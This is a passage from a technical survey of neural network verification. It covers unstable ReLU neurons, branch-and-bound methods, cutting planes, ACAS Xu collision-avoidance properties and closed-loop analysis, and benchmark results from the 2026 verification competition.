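The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much computation verification needs. A network with 100,000 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, has at most about a million leaves, while one with 300 ReLUs, 200 of them unstable, can have up to 1.6 × 10^60. Bunel and colleagues relied on this in their image benchmarks, varying the difficulty by using many values of ε on the same network. Even the number of unstable ReLUs, u, gives only an upper limit on the number of leaves. In the network of separate pairs from the previous section, every neuron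 is unstable, yet the linear relaxation proves the property without a split.

### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Two trained networks with different numbers of unstable neurons usually differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether instability caused a difference in verification time. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, address this with ReluSplitter, a tool that replaces stable neurons with unstable ones computing the same function.

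In their example, x1 lies in [1, 4] and x2 in [1, 2]. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) receives values between 3 and 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and builds

a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3.5),  b = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 3.5),  ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the last neuron still receives x1 + x2 + 1, and the network's output doesn't change for any input. But a and b receive values in [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5], so both are unstable. Where a should be 0, its relaxation now allows values up to 0.94. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 conceivable patterns of these neurons instead of 4. The number of regions can at most double, because a and b switch along the same line.

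Li and Nguyen started from queries that the verifiers could solve within 60 or 120 seconds and made two larger versions of each. They added the unstable neurons to one version and, as a control, added the same number of neurons to the other with weights chosen to avoid adding instability. In the table, a slowdown of 0 means no change from the original query, and 1 means the verifier took twice as long. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and the last two benchmarks use small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each.

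| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Unstable, mean | Unstable, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| MNIST | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
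| MNIST | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

With one exception, the extra neurons in the control added little time, and the unstable ones added much more. The medians are low because the verifiers finish many of these queries almost at once, so most of the measured time is start-up. The means probably understate the effect on harder queries, because the time limit for the new versions was only three times the original limit. When Li and Nguyen gave 55 timed-out image queries 20 minutes each, only 7 finished.

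Slowdowns are smallest on ACAS Xu. Its five inputs may limit the number of regions, or a verifier may split the inputs and so never branch on the new neurons, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of instability, because ReluSplitter randomly rescales the new neurons' weights, and Li and Nguyen note that rescaling can itself loosen some kinds of bounds.

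### Training for stable neurons

Developers can also reduce u before verification begins. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019, adding a penalty to the training objective for each neuron whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. Making the weights sparser had already made some queries feasible, and the penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Li and Nguyen cite successors from 2024 and 2025. One newer approach adds a training reward for neurons that keep the same state at a training image and at slightly altered copies of it, which leaves fewer unstable neurons and tightens the bounds of the rest.

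Making neurons stable limits what a network can compute, because a network whose neurons are all stable over a box is affine on that box. This may matter little in a tiny box around one image, but over a large region it would rule out any nonlinear behaviour. The penalty also competes with accuracy during training. On colour photographs with changes of up to 8/255 per input value, Xiao and colleagues' network classified about 40 percent of test images correctly, and they could prove robustness for about 20 percent. Ordinary classifiers get more than 90 percent of such images right. Much of that gap comes from adversarial training and the network's small size, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost to stability alone.

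Someone who has to verify a network as it is can't retrain it, so the remaining options are tighter bounds and better choices of split.

### Mixed-integer programming

A general-purpose solver can carry out the neuron splits itself. The standard encoding, which Bunel and colleagues credit to Tjeng and Tedrake, gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU receives z between l and u and returns a, the constraints are

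a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The second and fourth constraints force a = z when δ = 1, and the first and third force a = 0 when δ = 0. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program, and then branches on variables with fractional values. For a given z, δ = (z − l)/(u − l) allows the largest a, and this maximum lies on the upper line of the triangle relaxation. Branching on δ is therefore the same as splitting the neuron, with the same relaxation for neurons not yet split.

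Stable neurons need no δ, so good bounds make the program smaller as well as tighter. Albarghouthi wrote in 2021 that the constraint-based approach had scaled to networks with about 100,000 ReLUs. Searching anything like 2^100,000 patterns is impossible, so the bounds must have let the solver settle or skip nearly all of them.

Each linear program is slow to solve when the network is large. For a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds per program, or about 21,000 subproblems per hour. With 4,804 ReLUs, they needed more than 2 seconds, or fewer than 1,800 subproblems per hour. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds with a faster method.

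### Split constraints in bound propagation

Bound propagation handles many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, but its basic form uses only the input box and leaves out constraints such as z ≥ 0. β-CROWN, a 2021 method now part of α,β-CROWN, adds these constraints using multipliers, written β.

The leaf x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 of the triangle shows how this works. To prove that ReLU(x3 − x1) is off there, the verifier needs an upper bound of 0 on x3 − x1. The box alone gives 1. But x1 − x2 and x2 − x3 are both at least 0 in this branch, so adding any nonnegative multiple of them can only raise the expression:

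x3 − x1 ≤ x3 − x1 + β(x1 − x2) + β(x2 − x3) = (1 − β)(x3 − x1).

The bound over the box is ½ with β = ½ and 0 with β = 1, which is enough to determine whether the neuron is active. In general, each constraint has its own multiplier. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them with gradient steps and stop once the bound is good enough, without solving a linear program exactly.

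Zhou and colleagues also use the split to shrink the input box. When their verifier fixes a neuron, it translates the constraint into a linear constraint on the inputs and clips the box as it does in input splitting.

### The relaxation barrier and cutting planes

In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that methods which relax every neuron separately can't produce tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the tightest relaxation of each neuron. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and in their experiments a large gap often remained between it and the exact answer. For the triangle, the barrier is at 3.

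The barrier concerns a single bound on the whole box, so splitting gets past it. A verifier can also get past it without splitting by constraining several neurons together. In the triangle, the differences x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x3 − x1 always add up to 0, and the positive ones add up to the gap between the largest and smallest inputs. Hence

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x1) ≤ 1,

whereas separate relaxations allow 1.5. The other three neurons obey the same inequality, and adding the two gives the true maximum of 2 with no splits at all. For ten separate triangles, 20 such inequalities replace a tree with 60 million leaves. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* uses constraints on groups of neurons in this way, and splits neurons where they are not enough.

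An inequality like this is a cutting plane, or cut. It removes part of the relaxation but no real behaviour of the network. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation so that it can use cuts, but the verifier still has to find useful ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents a method called BICCOS that extracts them from finished parts of the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the branch where neuron A is on and neuron B is off. No counterexample can combine those two states, so the verifier can add

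δA + (1 − δB) ≤ 1

to every other subproblem. Wherever A is on, B must now be on too. A cut that names fewer neurons rules out more patterns, and BICCOS scores how much each neuron on the path contributed in order to shorten its cuts. A shorter cut is valid only if the property still holds with fewer neurons fixed. The paper reports hundreds of useful cuts in a single search, and more solved queries than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks, including networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

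In a related technique, the older solvers Reluplex and Planet analyse conflicts to find combinations of neuron states that can't occur in a counterexample. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse such combinations from one query in later, related ones (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

### Choosing the neuron

Splitting on a poorly chosen neuron near the root makes the search much longer. If the first split doesn't improve the bound, both branches need the full search and the tree doubles in size.

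Bunel and colleagues' rule for choosing a neuron, BaBSR, estimates how much the output bound would improve if the verifier split each unstable neuron. One backward pass through the network gives all the estimates, however many neurons there are. The estimates are rough because each one changes only the neuron's own terms and ignores its effect on other neurons. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the standard in recent work is Filtered Smart Branching. This method uses quick scores to pick a few candidates, then computes bounds for each of them.

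*Lookahead Branching* studies rules that use even more computation for each decision, and finds that the trial computations can also make some splits unnecessary. If a trial proves the property with a neuron on, every remaining counterexample must have that neuron off, so the verifier can fix it without creating two branches. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trains a graph neural network to imitate a computationally intensive rule with less computation, and *Learning to Split* trains a rule with reinforcement learning.

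The scores used to choose which neuron to split can become less useful as the search goes on. On the digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was much faster than a mixed-integer solver on easy queries but slightly slower on the hardest ones. On the larger classifier, it was faster throughout, but the linear programs there were so slow that the search trees stayed small. Bunel and colleagues suspect that after many splits the scores, which are rough estimates, no longer reflect the real gains from splitting.

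### Inputs or neurons

When a network has many inputs, splitting one of them barely tightens the bounds. Suppose a first-layer neuron has equal weights on all d inputs. Halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by 1/(2d), which is 10 percent for five inputs and 0.06 percent for 784. Splitting a neuron removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, regardless of d. An input split, however, tightens the bounds of every neuron that depends on that input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that smaller input boxes make neurons much more likely to become stable.

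Bunel and colleagues ran both kinds of splitting on the same queries. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, cutting the longest side of the box and splitting neurons performed about equally well when the bounds were equally tight. Choosing which input to cut by estimating the gain from each possible cut made a bigger difference. It reduced the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten, and this version solved 98.4 percent of the 188 queries within an hour, compared with 79.3 percent in two hours for Reluplex.

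The next tests used digit classifiers, where all 784 inputs vary. On queries that a mixed-integer solver could handle within 100 seconds, the careful input splitter solved some, but far fewer than that solver did. BaBSR, which splits neurons, did better than the mixed-integer solver, but four other methods that split neurons, including Reluplex and Planet, solved none of these queries in the same time. At this dimension, a method that splits neurons therefore also needed bounds that were quick to compute and a good rule for choosing the neuron.

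A small number of inputs doesn't always favour input splitting either. Bunel and colleagues built 81 small networks, called TwinStream, with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer. The two input splitters performed worst on them, and the mixed-integer solver performed best. Fixing one neuron in such a network can also fix several others, as it did for the pairs in the triangle. BaBSR also did badly, because its scores don't account for this effect.

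These tests ran on a single processor core and mostly used linear programs, so the times are a poor guide to the speed of current tools. Later work often assumes that input splitting suits networks with few inputs and neuron splitting suits those with many. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, leaves ACAS Xu out of its tests of a neuron-splitting rule on the grounds that input splitting is effective there and intractable for images. That statement justifies the choice of benchmarks without measuring both methods again.

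A verifier can also combine input splits and neuron splits. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) treats both as cuts through one set of possible inputs. In its two-input example, the set is a square, and the neuron switches along the diagonal. A single neuron split follows that line exactly, whereas input splits, which run parallel to the sides, would need ever smaller boxes along it. For deeper neurons the line is only approximate, because the method encloses the earlier ReLUs with linear functions and error terms.

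## ACAS Xu: exhaustive checks on a five-input network

Katz and colleagues published ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, and developers have tested new verifiers on them ever since. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, few enough that either input splitting or neuron splitting may finish.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a score for each possible advisory in millions of situations. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, explain that the resulting table takes gigabytes of storage, too much for practical flight hardware. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate a two-gigabyte table in 2.4 megabytes. These networks belong to an early prototype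 of the system.

The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The system uses seven quantities, but two of them only select which network to run. These are the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine. The selected network receives the other five. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give the ranges on which the designers trained the networks:

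| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

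### One property in full

Property 9 concerns the network for a previous advisory of "weak right" and 5 seconds until loss of vertical separation. The input box is:

- 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000
- −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14
- −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592
- 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150
- 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150

For every input in this box, the score for "strong left" must be lower than the other four scores. The box covers situations where the intruder is less than a mile and a half away, between 8 and 23 degrees to the right, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The network must switch its advice from a right turn to a sharp left turn.

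The other properties have the same form. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. In the competition's version of the benchmark, verifiers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

### From days to seconds

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals and input splitting, followed in 2018. In 2021, Jia and Rinard cited an early version of nnenum, by Bak and colleagues, as the first verifier to handle properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes per query. It still took 1.7 hours on property 7.

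In 2026, Ladner and colleagues limited each query to 116 seconds so that the whole benchmark would fit into six hours. Three tools solved all 186 queries. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. They solved property 7 in less than two minutes, at least 50 times faster than in the earlier result.

| Tool | Graphics processor | Proofs (of 139) | Counterexamples (of 47) | Penalties |
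|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | yes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | yes | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | no | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| Bright | yes | 133 | 46 | 0 |
| ACT | yes | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| NNV | yes | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| SobolBox | no | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| Agate | yes | 85 | 0 | 46 |
| n2v | yes | 80 | 38 | 0 |
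| SuperSimple | no | 54 | 38 | 0 |

SobolBox's 115 "proofs" rest only on sampling, and the output bug mentioned earlier explains why Agate has no counterexamples.

Most of these queries take a small fraction of the 116 seconds. The first 45 properties in the competition's listing are true. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds and Vibecheck in 3.3 to 5.4, not counting startup time. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of them.

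### Better algorithms and faster machines

Algorithms are easier to compare on equal hardware, because comparisons across years mix improvements in software with improvements in hardware. Bunel and colleagues ran their verifiers on a single processor core, so faster chips or graphics processors can't explain their best input splitter's clear lead over Reluplex.

The 2026 results also suggest that a graphics processor is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on this benchmark. nnenum proved all 139 true properties on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. Agate split the input box on a graphics processor but used plain interval bounds, and it proved only 85. It solved three of the first 45 queries listed, in 38, 51 and 97 seconds. PyRAT took about 1.2 seconds for each of the same three on the same type of machine. Agate is an early, unfinished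 tool, so its bounds may not explain the whole gap, but slow code alone is unlikely to explain a 30- to 80-fold difference.

nnenum is the closest thing to a continuous record of one tool, but its developers changed the software between the 1.7-hour result and the 2026 competition, and the competition's machines were different too. How much of its speed-up came from hardware is therefore unclear.

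### Why the checks finish

A network with five inputs has few enough dimensions to verify by splitting its input space into boxes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN without clipping needed an average of about 12,000 subproblems per verified query, excluding one unusually hard query that needed about 5.5 million. A uniform grid of 12,000 boxes would cut each of the five inputs into only six or seven pieces. With 784 inputs, that many boxes would be enough to halve only 13 of them.

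The number of subproblems also depends on the margin by which a property holds and on the accuracy of the bounds. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties without splitting, because the bounds for the whole input box were enough. The one hard query needed about 460 times as many subproblems as the average. With five inputs, boxes 3.4 times narrower in each dimension would account for that. By the estimate in the section on input splitting, a margin 3.4 times smaller would require boxes that narrow if the bounds were equally accurate, so the hard query's margin need not be dramatically smaller than the others.

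The small number of neurons matters too. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a similar collision-avoidance problem with the same five inputs as the ACAS Xu networks. One has five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and the other has seven hidden layers of 100. ReluVal needed 0.6 seconds to check property 9 on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one, about 275 times as long. The large network has nearly six times as many parameters, so each box takes longer, but that probably explains only a small part of the increase. The remaining factor of roughly 50 must come from additional boxes. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the larger one may also compute a steeper function, but the result shows that five inputs do not guarantee a quick check.

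Neuron splitting benefits more directly from the network having only 300 ReLUs. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu, it did about as well as splitting the input box along its longest side. The networks have both few inputs and few ReLUs, and at least two search methods can take advantage of this, so the evidence doesn't show that low input dimension alone is why these checks finish.

Because the inputs have physical meaning, an engineer can write a useful property as a box, although this doesn't make the search any faster. For example, "the intruder is between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away" sets a lower and an upper limit on one coordinate. A verifier that checks the whole box therefore checks a range of real encounters, many of which may be absent from the training data.

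Some of the boxes are also narrow in one dimension. In property 9, the intruder's relative heading varies by only 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. All five inputs can vary, but a verifier may never have to split the heading's range.

### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard avoid the search by adding a new first layer to the network, which rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed list. The original network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can run it on each one and check the result.

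Their lists contain the values from the lookup table on which they trained the network. There are 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings, 4 speeds for the ownship and 4 for the intruder, which gives

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points.

Julian and colleagues could not share the training data for the original networks for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard therefore adapted HorizontalCAS, an open-source system from the same group, and trained new networks on its tables. The speeds in these tables only range from 50 to 200 feet per second. They chose property 9 because its box fits these tables best, and because it usually takes verifiers the longest. Their results are as follows:

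| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the lookup table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9, several cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| 60 grid points for property 9, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

One pass over the whole grid is enough to check any number of such properties, because the verifier can compare the stored outputs with each condition. Its running time depends on the size of the grid and the time to run the network once, so it grows far more slowly with network size than ReluVal's. Jia and Rinard report that the 60-point check is tens of thousands of times faster than ReluVal on the large network, but a full pass over the grid is about 200 times faster on that network and only 1.6 times faster on the small one.

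The verifier has to check every grid point that an allowed input rounds to, even if the point lies outside the box. In property 9, for example, a direction of −0.4 radians rounds to −0.471, which is outside. Jia and Rinard's formal definition includes such points, but their count of 60 seems to leave them out. Including them would give three directions, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds, so the total would be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. The pass over all 860,672 grid points does not have this problem.

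Rounding has no effect at the grid points, so the rounded network matches the lookup table there as often as the original does. Between grid points, it can change the advisory. Neighbouring directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can misplace the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error is about 3,900 feet sideways. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because Julian and colleagues found in simulation that looking up the nearest table entry gives effective advice. The rounding layer adds about 2 percent to the running time.

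The proof applies only to the network with the rounding layer. If an aircraft ran the original network, the network's behaviour between the grid points would still be unchecked.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the sum is rounded to 100,000,000. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1. The same network can therefore return slightly different outputs on different hardware or with different software.

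A property that holds by a wide margin will usually still hold despite such small differences. If the margin is close to zero, a verifier could correctly prove the property for the exact network while the deployed network violates it. The verifier's own calculations can also be wrong, which Bak and Tran cite as a weakness of methods that analyse the inside of the network. ReluVal rounds its bounds outward, which keeps them valid for the exact network but not necessarily for the deployed one.

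Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples whose outputs fell short of violating the property by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires an output of at most 1, the true maximum is 0.99995 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for a "counterexample" with an output of 0.99995. In 2026, the organisers, Ladner and colleagues, required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region and evaluated it with one fixed version of standard software. An output that counts as a violation only because of the tolerance still earns points, but can't overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so it can't be used to determine what the exact network would do in such a case.

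PyRAT is designed to account for floating-point errors. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers claim floating-point soundness without restriction, and PyRAT ran that year on a machine without a GPU. In the 2026 description, they limit the claim to CPUs, but PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU. Its 186 correct answers on ACAS Xu may therefore not all have this guarantee.

Enumeration over a grid avoids the difficulty because it doesn't model the network's arithmetic. If the verifier runs the same software on the same hardware as the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of both, it checks the same outputs the aircraft will get, including rounding errors. Jia and Rinard note that enumeration also works for network designs that existing verifiers don't yet support.

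### What "exhaustive" covers

A completed check of property 9 covers every combination of the five inputs in its box, including those that testing would miss. But the box makes up only about one part in 32 million of the network's input space by volume. This is the product of its shares of the five input ranges, which are about 8 percent for distance, 4 percent for direction, 0.16 percent for heading, 4.5 percent for the ownship's speed and 12.5 percent for the intruder's speed.

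Other properties have larger boxes, and volume is a crude measure, since dangerous encounters may be concentrated in a small part of the space. Still, none of the ten properties requires the right advisory across the whole input space, and the 186 results don't cover the networks' behaviour outside the boxes. Property 1, for example, applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the top 5 percent of its speed range.

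Each query also concerns one network and one input at a time. The older competition format could not express a property such as "a small change in distance never reverses the turn", which compares two runs of the same network. The format introduced in 2026 can express such properties, as well as properties that relate several networks. Two new benchmarks use it with the ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, "isomorphic" compares networks with each other, and "monotonic" checks whether outputs move consistently in one direction as an input changes. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries in each benchmark, with about 100 seconds per query. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in the monotonic benchmark.

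Proving a property of one network run does not establish what happens over a whole encounter. The system issues a new advisory every second, the aircraft turns, and the next network receives the new situation, so whether two aircraft collide depends on the entire sequence.

### The closed loop

A closed-loop analysis covers the movement of the aircraft as well as the networks. The starting situation is still described by five numbers, apart from the vertical timing, but the calculation is much deeper. In a one-minute encounter, the system runs a network with six hidden layers about 60 times, for a total of 360 hidden layers and 18,000 ReLUs. Between runs, it may switch networks and must convert the new positions into a distance and angles.

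Bak and Tran simplified the problem in the system's favour. In their model, the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, the intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It is unsafe if they are later less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. A real system would face harder conditions, but a failure under these conditions shows a flaw in the system itself.

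As in Jia and Rinard's method, a grid limits the number of inputs the networks can receive. Bak and Tran round the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds. They then work backwards from the collisions, because the possible collisions occupy a much smaller space than the possible starting situations:

1. They divide all unsafe situations into small sets and combine each set with every possible last advisory.
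2. For each set, they compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because, for a fixed advisory, one second of flight is a linear transformation of the positions and velocities.
3. They divide the earlier situations into grid cells and run the networks on each cell. A cell remains only if a network really issues the advisory that leads to the collision.
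4. They repeat this for the remaining cells. If none are left, no encounter can end in the original set. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, they have found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the first step produces 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets. The factors count the positions, the two speeds, the headings, the last advisories, and whether the aircraft are flying level with each other or changing relative height. The search found collisions in the rounded system, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters without rounding, and the aircraft also collided under the original networks.

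In one of these encounters, the advisories cause the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. Based on the starting state, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight on. When they are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises the ownship to turn right, and it continues to advise right turns until the aircraft are 254 feet apart, about a minute after the start. In another encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix that case.

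A third collision, after 159 steps, seems to involve how the inputs represent angles. The directions −π and π both mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction crosses from one to the other, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Checking a box that stops at −π or π can't reveal such a change in advisory, because the inputs on the other side belong to a different box.

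These collisions do not contradict the proved properties, which only require particular advisories in particular situations. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. All 3.7 million cases passed, in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a real collision at 964.

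The positive result holds only for the system with rounded inputs, so the original system could still fail between grid points. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once per second. The aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so a brief pass within 500 feet could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

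In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a closed-loop result for HorizontalCAS, which is simpler than ACAS Xu and whose networks had half as many neurons per layer. With speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, their analysis took 227 processor hours and used 74 million parts. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds with 38,400 sets. The older method can include sensor errors and delayed pilot reactions, which Bak and Tran leave out, so the results differ in scope.

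Random testing would have found some of these failures, but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, under the same favourable assumptions. About one in 88,000 ended in a collision, nearly always between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. Another 150 million simulations, with the relative height changing, produced only about seven collisions, none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second.

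## Measured effects of dimension and size in verification benchmarks

The ACAS Xu networks have few inputs and few neurons, so results on them can't separate the effect of input dimension from that of network size. Other benchmarks in the 2026 competition include networks with two inputs and millions of parameters, and networks with thousands of inputs and fewer than 100,000 parameters.

### Results by number of inputs

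The main track of the competition has 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 and left 209 unsolved. PyRAT, which finished third, solved 2,679 and left 694 unsolved. PyRAT is better than a typical entrant, but its results are easier to compare because its developers entered it in every benchmark. CORA, the median tool by number of queries solved, solved 1,776 but skipped several benchmarks. The unsolved counts include timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown", all of which Ladner and colleagues give zero points, as well as the occasional wrong answer.

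Grouping the benchmarks by number of inputs gives these totals:

| Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 1,471 | 1,470 (99.9%) | 1,363 (93%) |
| In between, or mixed | 545 | 544 (99.8%) | 448 (82%) |
| 784 or more | 1,357 | 1,150 (85%) | 868 (64%) |

Both tools do worse on networks with many inputs, as the earlier sections suggest. But nearly three quarters of the queries in the first row come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose network has only 128 ReLUs and classifies numerical encodings of sentences. Several of the image benchmarks in the last row also leave out easy queries. Comparisons within one benchmark, or between closely related ones, hold more factors constant.

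### Two inputs and up to 67 million parameters

James Ferlez proposed a benchmark of two-level lattice networks. A lattice network computes N affine functions of its inputs, takes the smallest value within each of M groups of these functions, and returns the largest of those minima. The benchmark sets M equal to N and uses eight sizes, from N = 8 to N = 64. A program generates the networks at random, all with two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. The property to be verified compares the output with a random threshold.

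The parameter count grows about 4,000-fold, from 17 thousand to 67 million. Many of these parameters are zero, because the benchmark stacks the separate minimum calculations into ordinary fully connected layers.

With two inputs, the function must be far simpler than one might expect from 67 million parameters. The order of the N affine functions changes only across lines where two of them are equal. These lines divide the plane into cells, and the output is affine on each cell. For N = 8, there are 28 lines and at most 407 cells; for N = 64, there are 2,016 lines and at most about 2 million cells.

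The published results don't give the size of each network. However, running times rise in steps of four queries, which fits a list of 32 queries sorted by size, with four for each N. On that assumption, typical times for a proof are:

| Tool | N = 8 | N = 64 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 11.1 s | 15.5 s | 1.4-fold |
| α,β-CROWN | 1.1 s | 7.5 s | 7-fold |
| Bright | 19 s | 160 s | 8-fold |
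| Vibecheck | 1.9 s | 35 s | 18-fold |
| PyRAT | 0.3 s | 15.5 s | 55-fold |
| CORA | 3.5 s | 410 s | 120-fold |
| ACT | 1.1 s | none | last proof at N = 40 |
| NNV | 241 s | none | last proof at N = 24 |
| nnenum | 3.4 s | none | last proof at N = 8 |

Every tool in the table takes longer on the larger networks, but how much longer depends heavily on the tool. For the six that finished, time grows far more slowly than the number of parameters. (NeuralSAT takes about 11 seconds for almost any proof, however small the network, which hides part of its increase.)

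α,β-CROWN's times may increase mostly because each calculation takes longer, with little growth in the number of subproblems. Finding a counterexample may need little more than running the network, but it took nine times as long on the largest network (1.62 seconds) as on one of the smallest (0.18 seconds). ACT's times rise faster, from 1 second to about 8, 40, 125 and 306 seconds over the first five sizes. Continuing that trend gives nearly ten minutes for N = 48, about the average time limit, so ACT may have run out of time.

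SobolBox also gave the right answer on all 32 queries. With only two inputs, its sampling was evidently good enough to find the range of outputs.

### Five inputs and a much larger network

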